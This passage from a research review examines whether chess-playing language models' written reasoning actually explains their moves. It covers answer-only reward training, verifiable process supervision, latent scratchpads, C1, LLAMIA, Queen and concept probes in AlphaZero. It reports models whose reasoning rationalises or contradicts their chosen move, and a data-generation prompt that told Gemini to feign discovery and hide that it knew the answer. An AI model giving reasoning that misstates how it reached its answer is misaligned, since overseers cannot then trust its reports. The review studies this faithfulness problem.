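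The two models ended up about equally strong, but the quality of their reasoning differed. The last row shows the average of three grades that gpt-oss-120b gave for efficacy, efficiency and faithfulness on 400 positions. "Faithful" here means that the reasoning agrees with the answer, or is "true to the final answer", as Dionisopoulos and colleagues write in their conference summary. The single-move model averaged 2.2. Since neither of the other two grades can be below 1, its faithfulness grade was at most about 4.7.

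One published example received a 1 for faithfulness. The single-move model's reasoning covers moving the king to f2, then mentions that activating the rooks could be an option. It ends there, and the model answers b2b3, a move that doesn't appear in the reasoning. No reader could recover the move from this text, so it would fail Parfenova's test. The text may still have affected the answer, but it gives no reason for b2b3.

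### Hidden skill or better rationalising

Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the single-move model has strong latent skill but weak verbal skill. Fine-tuning taught it to produce a good move without writing anything first, and the reward never required its text to improve to the same level. Its text may therefore rationalise a move it has "already decided". They think training on lines may teach a model how positions develop and what they are worth, which may keep its reasoning connected to its answer.

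Dionisopoulos and colleagues offer this only as a possibility. The scores could also mean that the model became better at justifying moves it had already chosen, because writing lines from a first move to a verdict is practice for much of that task. A judge that checks only whether the reasoning agrees with the move cannot distinguish between these explanations. Deleting parts of the reasoning, as Chen and colleagues did for four-in-a-row, could help. The chess models are public, but Dionisopoulos and colleagues report no such test on them.

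The judge's grades are also rather unstable. Two of the researchers graded samples blindly, and their faithfulness grades correlated with the judge's at 0.68 and 0.43. An earlier version of the study, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data in Sequential Domains* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2025), reports an average quality of 6.1 for a model fine-tuned partly on written explanations of engine lines, and counts it among the models that stayed faithful. In the published version the score is 2.4, although the model's chess results are identical. The scores of the two models in the table hardly changed between versions, so the main contrast still holds.

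The benefit of training on lines was not clear in smaller runs. With a quarter of the fine-tuning data and half as many positions for reinforcement learning, quality fell from 4.2 to 2.4 after training on lines without the extra material, and from 4.7 to 3.1 with it. For the corresponding single-move models, quality fell to 2.1 and 2.4. The evidence for the benefit therefore comes mostly from the larger runs with a single base model.

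The text became more accurate even where it no longer matched the answer. The language model Llama 4 Maverick listed the moves and pieces mentioned in the reasoning, and a chess program checked them against the board. Hallucinations, meaning mentions of illegal moves or pieces that weren't there, became rarer although the reward did not depend on them. Presumably the model's better knowledge of the board improved both its text and its moves. But a text without hallucinations can still be unrelated to the answer, as when it mentions only a legal king move to f2 and the answer is b2b3. The original Qwen2.5 had the opposite problem, with reasoning that scored 6.3 for quality although only 12% of the moves it mentioned were legal.

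### Rewarding claims that a program can check

If rewarding only the answer lets the text drift, one remedy is to reward the text as well. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* with a method they call verifiable process supervision, which rewards a model for intermediate claims that a program can check against the rules of chess or Stockfish's analysis.

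The program first has to find the claims, so Kim, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 10,000 positions with reasoning in fixed wording, generated from Stockfish's analysis. C1, the model in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), was also trained on engine analysis written out as text. For each of three top moves, the text covers what the move captures, whether it gives check or mate, how play might continue, and how good the resulting position is, in pawns and as a win rate. It ends with the best move.

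The models then practised on Lichess puzzles by reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = format + accuracy + λ · (w(1) · r(1) + … + w(7) · r(7))

The format term rewards the required layout. The accuracy term is the win probability that the network of Ruoss and colleagues predicts after the chosen move. Each r is a grade from 0 to 1 for one kind of claim, the weights w add up to 1, and λ, which sets the importance of the reasoning, was also 1. The seven grades work as follows:

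- A win rate earns full marks if it is within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's. The grade then falls in a straight line to zero at 10 points. If Stockfish gives 80% and the model states 75%, the grade is 1 − 4.9/9.9, or about 0.5.
- A score in pawns earns full marks within 0.1 pawns and nothing beyond three, or if it favours the wrong side.
- A continuation is compared with Stockfish's principal variation, and agreement on the early moves counts most.
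- Captures, checks and forced mates have a grade each, which depends mainly on the rules for the first two and on Stockfish for the third.
- The consistency grade requires the final choice to be the move with the highest win rate stated in the text.

The weights change during training so that the model focuses on what it does worst. Each grade's weight is proportional to e^((1 − μ)/T), subject to a minimum, where μ is the grade's running average and a smaller T concentrates more of the weight on low-scoring grades. With T = 1, a grade averaging 0.05 receives about 2.6 times the weight of a grade averaging 1. The models soon learned to recognise checks, and most of the weight moved to harder claims, especially the continuation.

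### Equal moves, unequal reasoning

The table compares the first stage with two ways of continuing from it. One rewards only format and accuracy ("answer only"), and the other adds the reward for claims. The two models are Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1.

| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in win rates, percentage points | Captures described correctly | Choice has the highest stated win rate |
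|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first stage | 21.2% | 31.0 | 39.9% | 96.1% |
| Qwen, answer only | 53.4% | 45.2 | 21.5% | 72.1% |
| Qwen, answer and claims | 53.6% | 21.8 | 61.5% | 97.8% |
| Llama, first stage | 21.5% | 34.6 | 46.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama, answer only | 54.1% | 73.2 | 12.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama, answer and claims | 54.5% | 28.6 | 52.3% | 98.5% |

Reinforcement learning raised the share of best moves to about 54%, in positions with 27 legal moves on average, whether it rewarded only the answer or also rewarded claims. The reasoning improved only when training also rewarded claims. With answer-only training, the text often relied on stock phrases. In one position, Qwen's text gave nearly identical analysis for two different checking moves, including a "forced mate in 10" for each.

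Kim, Wang and colleagues infer from the last column that the answer-only Llama contradicted its own analysis in nearly 70% of positions. Some of these cases are probably omissions rather than contradictions, because the scoring counts a missing win rate as an error of 100 percentage points. They note that answer-only models often left win rates out or gave nearly the same one to every move. A smaller Qwen model with 4 billion parameters ended with an average error of 100 points and a consistency of zero, as a model would if it no longer stated win rates. Its move accuracy was 54.6%, slightly higher than when the same model was rewarded for its claims, so it evidently didn't need to state win rates to find good moves.

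The evaluation also overstates the gains from rewarding claims, because it covers the kinds of claim that training rewarded. Even so, the stated win rates were off by 22 and 29 points on average, far beyond the 10 points at which the reward reaches zero. Fewer than four in ten moves in the continuations matched Stockfish's.

Three language models also graded the reasoning, using a procedure adapted from GCC-Eval, the automatic judge of chess commentary. For both Qwen and Llama, they compared two models of equal accuracy, one trained with rewarded claims and one trained on answers alone without the first stage. The overall grades, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 3.42 against 2.58 for Qwen and 3.27 against 2.27 for Llama. This check is not fully independent, because the graders were told to look for concrete evidence such as continuations and win rates when grading clarity, and the fixed wording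 always supplies it.

The GCC-Eval paper proposes training commentary systems on a judge's scores, and another experiment bears on that proposal. Kim, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using grades from GPT-4o-mini as the reward instead of checked claims. GPT-4o gave the resulting reasoning an overall grade of 2.25, compared with 3.42 when checked claims were rewarded and 2.71 for answer-only training. The model had started thinking out loud, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4o-mini graded its self-questioning as careful reasoning.

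### Whether the model uses its claims

A true claim in the reasoning may still have no effect on the move the model chooses. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Kim, Wang and colleagues altered the finished reasoning and had the model answer from the altered text. When they edited the text so that a different move had the highest win rate, the model rewarded for its claims changed its answer in 93.6% of positions, and the answer-only model did so in 41.5%. When they replaced the move named in the conclusion, the figures were 83.6% and 57.8%.

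The model with rewarded claims uses its own stated win rates to choose its move, so the link between text and move is causal and not just agreement. The consistency reward teaches this directly, since the surest way to earn it is to choose the move with the highest stated win rate.

The experiment does not show how the model arrives at the win rates. The model could settle on a move internally and then give that move the highest win rate. Altering the win rate would still change the answer, even though the unaltered text would be a rationalisation. Similarly, a competition judge might choose a winner and then fill in a score sheet to match. Altering the sheet before the announcement would change the winner, but the original scores were not the reason for the judge's decision.

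Kim, Wang and colleagues altered only the win rates and the conclusion, so their experiment also doesn't cover the claims a reader would be most likely to take as reasons. For example, the model might write that a rook captures a pawn, give a continuation and state a win rate of 87%. The capture and the continuation could both be correct without having affected the 87%. Testing whether they did would require changing the stated capture or continuation and seeing whether the model then writes a different win rate.

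An important part of the decision also happens before the text begins. A model that discusses three of 27 moves has already set aside the other 24, and the fixed wording gives no reason for that. This selection may account for much of the model's skill. The two kinds of training also produce equal accuracy, which suggests that some of the skill lies outside the stated reasoning. Whatever a model with poor or missing win rates uses to find the best moves, the model with better claims could be using too.

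### Reasoning steps without words

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) examined intermediate steps that nobody can read. The study fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 12,002 chess positions with explanations in five fixed sections, then replaced the first two sections with four vectors. Each vector is the model's internal state, fed back as the next input in place of a word. Researchers often describe such vectors as a scratchpad, and they could in principle hold several lines of thought at once. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%.

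To test whether the model used the vectors, Kshirsagar replaced them with random noise of the same size. The trained model gave a legal move in 58% of positions with the original vectors and 60% with noise. Removing the vectors lowered the rate only to 57%, but setting them to zero, an input unlike any in training, lowered it to 9%. The model from before reinforcement learning showed the same pattern. The trained model played the same move with noise as with the original vectors in 91% of positions, and noise had no measurable effect on how often the moves were legal. The vectors were almost the same for every board, so they could not have carried much information about the position.

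The last three sections of the explanation were still in words, and the experiment does not show whether the move depended on those sections. The experiment is also small, with one base model, one training run per model and 100 positions for most comparisons. The model chose Stockfish's best move only 9% to 10% of the time, which according to Kshirsagar is about as often as random legal moves would match it. A model that plays this badly may have had no useful reasoning to store in its vectors.

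The written explanations are a clearer case of text that is not based on the board. Before reinforcement learning, the model declared checkmate in 19 of the 100 positions, wrongly each time. On two unrelated boards it explained that material was irrelevant and that a rook "delivers a perpetual check", changing little except the rook's square. Perpetual check is a way to draw, so the phrase is wrong even as a description of checkmate. False checkmate explanations for different boards averaged 0.68 in similarity, compared with 0.27 for ordinary move explanations, on a scale where 1 means identical wording. Part of this difference is expected, because the checkmate texts all make the same claim and the others discuss different moves. Explanations of real checkmates would be a fairer comparison, but none of the 100 positions contained one.

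## Language models trained on an engine's analysis or connected to its network

Kshirsagar's model wrote confident explanations but had very little chess knowledge. Three other projects from 2026 used an engine to supply that knowledge. C1, published in March, was trained on Stockfish's analysis rewritten as prose. LLAMIA (September) and Queen (October) feed the internal state of a Leela network into a language model as the language model writes.

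### C1 and the pretence of discovery

Stockfish produces no prose for a language model to imitate, so in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues had another language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, write the prose. Stockfish searched each puzzle to depth 24, and Gemini then received the position, the solution, Stockfish's best line, and the puzzle's themes and difficulty rating. The researchers instructed Gemini to write four to ten sentences of analysis leading to the solution, without mentioning engine scores or showing any sign that it already had the answer. They call this Feigned Discovery Prompting.

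C1 is a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 39,609 of these texts and then trained by reinforcement learning on new puzzles, with a reward only for the correct move. It receives the position and the legal moves but none of the hints, and it writes an analysis before giving its move. Its accuracy on 900 test puzzles rose from almost zero to 40.9% after fine-tuning and 48.1% after reinforcement learning. Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the training texts, solves 40.8% on its own.

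Tang and colleagues claim that C1 generates "faithful, grounded explanations" and that their method captures the engine's full reasoning process. They treat the principal variation as a record of that process, but it leaves out the rejected alternatives and the reasons for the final evaluation. C1 learned less when Gemini received more of the search. In a trial with 8,000 texts, C1 solved 20.1% of the puzzles when Gemini received only the best line and 17.6% when it received several. Leaving out the alternatives makes sense for puzzles with one good move, but the text then reflects less of Stockfish's search.

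The training texts aren't faithful to Gemini's reasoning either. They are post-hoc rationalisations, because Gemini was instructed to justify a move that Stockfish had already chosen and to hide that it knew the answer. Tang and colleagues wanted the texts to read "like genuine reasoning rather than post-hoc rationalization". The pretence helped training, since accuracy in the 8,000-text trial fell from 20.1% to 16.3% without it.

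C1's text could still be faithful to C1's own computation, since C1 writes the analysis before the move. Tang and colleagues didn't test this by altering the text to see whether the move changed. They also rewarded only the final move in training. In the studies by Dionisopoulos and colleagues and by Kim, Wang and colleagues, this kind of reward often made the reasoning a worse guide to the move. The effect may be weaker in C1, because its training included a penalty for diverging too far from the fine-tuned model.

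Tang and colleagues suspect that the reasoning "may not faithfully capture the underlying logic for harder puzzles", since reinforcement learning didn't help with the hardest group. Accuracy on that group fell from 26% to 22%, but it has only 100 puzzles, so the drop could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the other half of their claim, that the reasoning is "grounded", because every training text ends in a move that Stockfish has checked.

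### LLAMIA and the cost of putting a network's state into words

An engine's best line contains little of what a chess network has computed about a position. In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to pass more of that computation to a language model without using words. Their model, LLAMIA, reads vectors that don't correspond to any word, as Kshirsagar's model does, but LLAMIA's vectors come from a chess network.

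The chess network is BT4, a version of Leela, and it stays unchanged during training. When the language model requests an assessment, a small connecting network converts Leela's activations from layer 14 of 15 into 32 vectors. The language model, a Qwen3 with 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, takes these as input along with ordinary text. It can also try out a move, request new vectors for the resulting position and compare.

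The connecting network trains first, on positions for which the unchanged language model has to name Leela's preferred move from the vectors. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the connecting network and the language model together for six tasks. A control version, LLAMIA-Verb, gets the same training and tools but receives Leela's assessment only as text, mainly its top moves with their probabilities, evaluations and continuations. Harini and colleagues define the verbalization debt as the difference in performance between the two versions. For commentary on whole games, it is

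0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35

on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives results for the largest models. For three tasks, the paper reports two different scores for LLAMIA, and both appear here.

| Task | Measure | GPT-5.1 with Leela's output as text | LLAMIA-Verb | LLAMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the move of a player with a given rating | Correct moves | 45% | 45% | 53% |
| The same for grandmasters, time pressure and mismatched players | Correct moves | 40% | 39% | 49% or 57% |
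| Ranking puzzles by difficulty | Rank correlation | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.71 or 0.67 |
| Ranking puzzles by how much people like them | Rank correlation | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Explaining single moves | BLEU-2 | 37.5 | 33.2 | 45.8 or 50.3 |
| Commenting on whole games | Language model's grade, 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

LLAMIA-Verb gets a summary of about 150 tokens, while LLAMIA gets the same summary plus the vectors. The vectors account for most of LLAMIA's performance, since a version trained on them alone scored 0.73 for commentary. The "verbalization debt" therefore measures what this particular summary leaves out, although the term suggests that both versions get the same information in different forms. A longer text might reduce the debt, for instance by including the probability of every legal move or the concept scores that Kim and colleagues extracted from Leela. A more capable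 language model also makes better use of a summary. GPT-5.1, with no training for the task, scored 0.15 higher than LLAMIA-Verb for commentary.

Harini and colleagues showed that the improvement comes from Leela's state and not just from the 32 extra vectors. When they filled the same slots with vectors from a network that represents the board but isn't a playing engine, commentary scored 0.29. When they trained LLAMIA with eight of the 32 vectors taken from unrelated positions, the score fell from 0.75 to 0.63.

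The commentary task uses 1,900 games narrated on the YouTube channel Agadmator, 100 of them for testing. GPT-4o graded the generated commentary for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, using Leela's lines and the original narration as references. The same kind of grade was the reward in LLAMIA's reinforcement learning, so comparing LLAMIA with GPT-5.1, which had no such training, is unfair. The comparison with LLAMIA-Verb is fairer because both versions were trained with that reward. LLAMIA was also well ahead before reinforcement learning, by 0.58 to 0.32.

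Twelve players rated at least 1700 also compared the two versions' comments on 15 positions. They preferred LLAMIA's in 72% of 180 judgements and rated them higher for accuracy (4.3 out of 5, against 3.2 for LLAMIA-Verb) and insight (4.2 against 2.5). After reading a comment, the players estimated which side stood better. In complex positions, their estimates correlated with Stockfish's evaluation at 0.69 after reading LLAMIA's comments, 0.28 after reading LLAMIA-Verb's, and 0.15 without any comment. Only five of the positions were complex, so the exact correlations are unreliable, but the gap between the two versions is large.

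Harini and colleagues conclude from the wider gap in insight that only LLAMIA conveys the "strategic rationale encoded in the engine's latent representations". The players could judge whether a comment was insightful, but not whether the insight came from Leela. The task also doesn't require Leela's reasons, because people made the moves in the annotated games and the reference texts explain those moves as people would. The language model can use anything in the engine's state that helps it produce such text, as in the joint training by Zang and colleagues.

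The ranking of puzzles by popularity is the clearest case. LLAMIA does far better at it than any text-only system, even though choosing a move doesn't require Leela to represent whether people enjoy a puzzle. Neither a small network trained directly on Leela's activations (−0.07) nor the language model trained without an engine (0.07) could predict popularity, but the language model connected to Leela reached 0.52. Apparently the language model can use information in Leela's state for a purpose other than choosing moves.

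### How Queen learned to explain

Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen, a model that chooses a move and explains it, whereas LLAMIA mostly comments on other people's moves. Queen connects another Leela network, the 240-million-parameter BT5, to SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters and hardly any chess training.

The connection uses cross-attention, which lets a language model look up information in another network at every word it writes. Leela keeps one vector for each of the 64 squares at each layer. Bhaskar and colleagues inserted 16 cross-attention blocks between the layers of SmolLM3, with Leela's early layers feeding early blocks and its late layers feeding late ones. Each block adds to the language model's internal state the quantity

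tanh(α) · (a(1) · v(1) + a(2) · v(2) + … + a(64) · v(64))

Here v(s) is a vector computed from Leela's state for square s, and a(s) is the weight the block gives that square for the current word. The weights sum to 1. The adjustable number α starts at zero, and since tanh(0) = 0, the language model at first behaves as if the block weren't there. Training then gradually increases the block's influence. SmolLM3 doesn't receive the position as text, so all its information about the board comes through these blocks.

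A course of questions with answers computed by a program teaches the blocks to read Leela's state. It has four stages:

1. Facts about the current board, such as which pieces stand on the g-file.
2. Possible moves on the current board, such as which pieces can give check.
3. Facts about the board after a given sequence of one to eight moves.
4. Possible moves, attacks and defences on that later board.

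The course trains only the blocks and the new tokens for squares and pieces, leaving Leela and SmolLM3 unchanged. The model finished with at least 96% of its answers correct in every stage. All these questions can be answered from the rules of chess, and none is about which moves Leela prefers or why.

Bhaskar and colleagues next fine-tuned the model on about 8,400 analyses by GPT-5.6 Sol to teach it what an explanation looks like. The model then improved through seven rounds of training on its own analyses. In each round, it proposed three moves in a position and explained the position after each. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merged the three explanations into one for the original position, and the merged texts became the next round's training data.

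A numerical rule decides which move the merged text will recommend. Each of the three explanations ends with an evaluation from the opponent's point of view, and the rule picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off:

value of a position = highest value of −(opponent's evaluation after the move)

If the opponent's evaluations are −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68, the moves are worth +2.25, −1.03 and −2.68 to the player, and the rule picks the +2.25 move. Repeating this step passes information back from later positions to earlier ones, much as minimax does, except that the next version of the model has to learn the result. Bhaskar and colleagues compare it to the Bellman update, a standard method for computing a situation's value from the values of the situations that can follow it.

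Stockfish checks the process at several points. If all three proposed moves are poor, Stockfish's best move replaces the worst one. If an explanation of a later position recommends a mistake, the procedure starts again from that position. In the merging prompt, each line ends before its first mistake. Bhaskar and colleagues discard a merged text if its line is worse than the model's original line where the two diverge. They also replace the stated evaluation with Stockfish's.

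When a merged text describes a move as best because the alternatives lead to worse positions, it correctly reports the comparison that selected the move, but the strategic reasons in the text played no part in the selection. A numerical rule fixes the move before Qwen justifies it, and the prompt forbids Qwen to depart from that choice "even if a child's narrative sounds more favorable", where a "child" is one of the three later positions.

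The finished model writes the kind of text that this comparison used to produce, but it does so in one pass, without making the comparison. Both published examples of its output briefly describe the position and then name the best move. The longer one discusses alternatives only after naming the move, so that discussion can't have influenced the choice. Queen may have weighed the alternatives internally first, but the order of the text gives no evidence that it did.

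### Sound moves and weaker reasons

Each model in the table below played 32 games against engines of known strength and was tested separately on 1,000 puzzles and 1,000 ordinary positions. A move counts as sound if it lowers Stockfish's estimate of the model's winning chances by less than 10 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the texts from 1 to 5 for choice of variations ("structure"), use of chess concepts, and fluency.

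| Model | Rating | Puzzles: first move sound | Puzzles: whole line sound | Ordinary positions: first move sound | Ordinary positions: whole line sound | Structure | Concepts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 97.1% | 66.6% | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 89.0% | 63.0% | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 86.8% | 61.5% | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
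| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 73.6% | 47.1% | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1 | 514 | 43.2% | – | 38.8% | – | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

Queen's rating was 1782 after the fine-tuning on Sol's analyses and rose to 2697 after the seven rounds, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast games on Lichess. It fell once, from 2539 to 2434, but a rating from 32 games can easily be off by 100 points. The Leela network inside Queen rates 2987 on the same scale, so it should score about 84% against Queen. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of expressing expert knowledge in language and call it a form of verbalization debt. This stretches the term, which Harini and colleagues use to compare two ways of informing a language model. Imperfect training could also account for the gap.

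Queen's first moves are much better than the lines it gives to justify them. In ordinary positions, 97.1% of its first moves are sound, but only 66.6% of its lines are sound throughout, so in roughly three positions out of ten it supports a sound move with a line that contains a mistake. In puzzles, its lead over Gemini shrinks from nine points for the first move to two for the whole line. Later moves are harder to get right, and a faulty line can still contain the true reason for the first move. But if Queen chose its moves by working out the lines it writes down, its flawed lines would probably lead to more bad first moves.

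The weakest result is the score of 2.76 for concepts. On the judge's scale, a 3 means the text is generally correct but has serious errors about motifs, and a 2 means such errors dominate. Luna uses concepts slightly better than Queen, although it plays nearly 900 rating points worse. In one published analysis, Queen writes that a black knight on f8 is still on its starting square, but black knights start on b8 and g8. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that such errors survive the merging and pass from one round to the next. Stockfish can reject a bad move, but it doesn't check whether a knight has moved or a pawn is weak. The grade may also be a little harsh, since Sol was judging a competitor against its own work.

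The evidence that Queen is coherent is therefore mixed. It matches Sol on structure, even though its analyses cover more moves and so give the judge more to criticise, but it falls well short of Sol on concepts, which supply most of the reasons a reader would take from the text.

### What the 514 rating means

Bhaskar and colleagues also tested whether the model needs Leela. They trained a version on the same series of questions and analyses by Sol, but gave it the board as a plain list of pieces instead of Leela's state. This version lost all 32 games, which gives it a nominal rating of 514, and found a sound first move in 9.7% of the puzzles. The corresponding version with Leela had a rating of 1782 and found a sound first move in 73.9%.

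The 514 is the rating of this early version, which never had Leela or went through the seven rounds of improvement, not of the finished Queen with Leela removed. A second early version, with Leela but without the course of questions, also scored 514. The two failures show that the model needed both Leela and the questions for a good start, but not which parts of Leela's state the finished Queen uses to pick a move.

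Another experiment replaced Sol's analyses with text generated from templates. A program built a small tree of moves, using Stockfish's neural network to score positions, and described each move by how it changed hand-written features such as mobility, king safety and threats. The model trained on these texts started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds, while the main version started at 1782 and reached 2346 after the same number of rounds. So Queen's strength doesn't depend on reasons written by a leading language model.

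A templated comment that a reply refutes a move is based on a comparison made in the search tree. Although the neural network's scores guided that search, the comment that a knight move "centralizes" the knight comes from the hand-written features. Unlike QBKG, the backgammon program from 1982, this program chooses moves with one evaluation and explains them with another.

### Whether Queen copies Leela

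Queen could have learned to read the favourite move from Leela's state and compose a justification for it. Bhaskar and colleagues tested for this in 1,000 positions where at least five moves come within 3% of the best winning chances, so that a player's choice reflects its own preference. Queen chose Leela's move in 46.2% of them, another of Leela's top five in 39.1%, and a move outside the top five in 14.7%. They conclude from these disagreements that Queen uses Leela's representations to make its own selection.

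This counts against exact copying. An imperfect copy would also disagree fairly often in these positions, because a small error can reverse the order of two moves that Leela rates about equally. The moves outside Leela's top five are harder to explain as small errors. However, 46.2% is well above the 20% expected from a player choosing at random among five equal moves, so Leela's ranking may well have some influence.

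The more Queen departs from Leela, the less its text can explain Leela's choices. When Queen recommends a different move from the one Leela prefers, Queen's reasons don't explain Leela's preference. Even when they choose the same move, their reasons may differ. Queen's text alone is therefore not enough to establish why Leela prefers a move, even though Queen contains all of Leela.

The test also doesn't show whether Queen's text reflects its own computation. The suspected shortcut is to take Leela's move and then add a justification, and disagreement with Leela is evidence against only the first part. Queen could compute its own move within its layers and then generate a justification to fit, and the percentages would be the same. Deleting text, as Chen and colleagues did, could show whether the description of the position at the start of Queen's output affects the move given after it.

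### What access to a network's state adds

A language model with access to Leela's state might use it only to locate the pieces, and then rely on its own knowledge of chess. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that something similar can happen when one language model describes the activations of another. They asked factual questions, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the original text. A Llama model trained to read the activations answered 64% correctly, as did an ordinary Llama model that saw only the text. Text reconstructed from the activations was also enough to answer most kinds of question about as well. When only the reading model had learned a fact, it often reported that fact as if it came from the activations.

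The course of questions trained Queen to reconstruct the board almost perfectly, but the board alone doesn't explain Queen's strength or the quality of LLAMIA's commentary. The early version of Queen that received a list of pieces could barely play, and LLAMIA's commentary was much worse when its vectors came from a network that only represents the board. Access to Leela's state evidently gives a language model knowledge about the position that it can't work out from the pieces, or at least provides that knowledge in a form that is far easier to use.

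Such knowledge can make a comment more accurate without making it a description of how Leela decides. Research on language models draws the same distinction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. A close match indicates that the description contains a good deal of information about the activation. The paper calls a claim faithful if it is true of the activation, and explicitly doesn't apply the term to accounts of the computation that follows. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that even a perfect match wouldn't reveal what the activation does. In chess, a list of all the pieces and their squares might allow a good reconstruction of the activations in Leela's early layers, but it wouldn't explain why Leela chose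 a move.

A comment can also omit something that Leela's state contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and distinguishes what the activations represent from what the reading model can put into words. This difference could partly explain Queen's low score for concepts. Leela may represent an outpost or a weak pawn correctly while SmolLM3, which learned its chess vocabulary from a few thousand analyses, uses the wrong word for it.

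To find out whether a comment gives Leela's reason for a move, researchers have to change Leela's activations. Suppose Queen recommends a rook move because it attacks a weak pawn, and Leela prefers the same move. If the comment is right and researchers could remove only the information about the pawn's weakness from Leela's activations, Leela's probability for the rook move should drop. If the probability stayed the same, the weak pawn would not be why Leela prefers the move, even if Queen stopped mentioning the pawn.

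## Which human concepts can be read from game-playing networks

Researchers can remove a pawn's weakness from Leela's activations only if something in those activations corresponds to a weak pawn. This isn't guaranteed, because Leela and AlphaZero learned chess by playing against themselves, and nobody taught them players' terms. If their internal states had nothing in common with human concepts, a comment about king safety could be true of the position but could not describe how the network chose its move. McGrath and colleagues had this possibility in mind when they warned of "some alternative rationalisation", and they probed AlphaZero for human concepts to test it.

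### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network represents danger to White's king. The researcher first needs a definition that a program can apply, such as "Black attacks at least two squares next to White's king", and many positions labelled yes or no by that definition. The next step is to run these positions through the network, without changing it, and record the activations a(1), a(2) and so on at one layer. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and turns the sum s into a probability:

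s = w(1) · a(1) + w(2) · a(2) + … + b

probability of danger = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities fit the labels. For example, a layer might have only two activations, with weights of 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −1. A position with activations of 2 and 0.5 has a sum of 1.5, so the probe gives an 82% probability of danger. Activations of 0.4 and 1 produce a sum of −1.4 and a probability of 20%. Researchers judge the probe by its accuracy on positions not used in training. If the concept is a number, such as a mobility score, the probe predicts the number, and researchers usually report r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

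A probe can score highly even if the network computes nothing about the king's safety, because the answer follows from the positions of the pieces. A powerful enough probe could work it out from any complete record of the board. Researchers therefore keep the probe simple and, for comparison, train it on the raw input and on the activations of an untrained network. If the trained network's activations give a much higher score, the network has made the concept easier to extract from information already in the input.

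Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a further check for probes of language models. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising it word by word, and defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with one more layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes are equally good at the real task, but the larger one can learn almost any labelling, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the language model. For the king example, the researcher could assign yes or no at random to each of the 64 squares and label every position by the square White's king stands on. If a probe learned these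 random labels nearly as well as real danger, much of its accuracy on danger would come from its own training rather than from the network it reads.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes, but they have critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task drops substantially when the probe works on a random network. The control score therefore depends on the network as well as the probe. For example, a network that clearly records the king's square would make a control task based on that square easy for any probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions why a probe should be penalised for memorising well. Low selectivity is a useful warning sign, but it does not prove that the network lacks the concept.

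### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for every concept at each of AlphaZero's 20 main layers and at many stages of its training. They took some concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, an old version that researchers still use because, as Sandmann and colleagues point out, the project removed all the hand-written terms in 2023. They wrote another 116 concepts themselves, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. They used positions from 100,000 human games. Each layer has 16,384 activations, and a penalty on the probes' weights forced them to rely on a small fraction of those activations.

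| Concept | How well the probes predicted it in the trained network |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 from about layer 10 |
| The player can capture the opponent's queen | High accuracy, rising over the first layers |
| The opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Accuracy rises through the whole network |
| Stockfish 8's score for threats | Best in an early layer, then much worse |
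| Stockfish 8's score for imbalance (particular combinations of pieces) | Best in an early layer, then much worse |
| Number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop | Low even at its best |

The result for checkmate threats is the most interesting because the network must compute something about the opponent's next move to represent them, and it does so without a search. Pawn concepts account for a disproportionate share of the failures.

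For many concepts, the probes did poorly on the raw input, on the untrained network and on the network early in training. Scores began to rise quickly after about 32,000 of the million training steps, and a second training run showed a similar pattern. Probes for random labels scored zero everywhere. This control is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's because each random label belongs to a position that never recurs, so learning it can't help a probe predict the labels of new positions. The comparisons with the raw input and the untrained network are better evidence that AlphaZero had learned to compute something related to the concepts.

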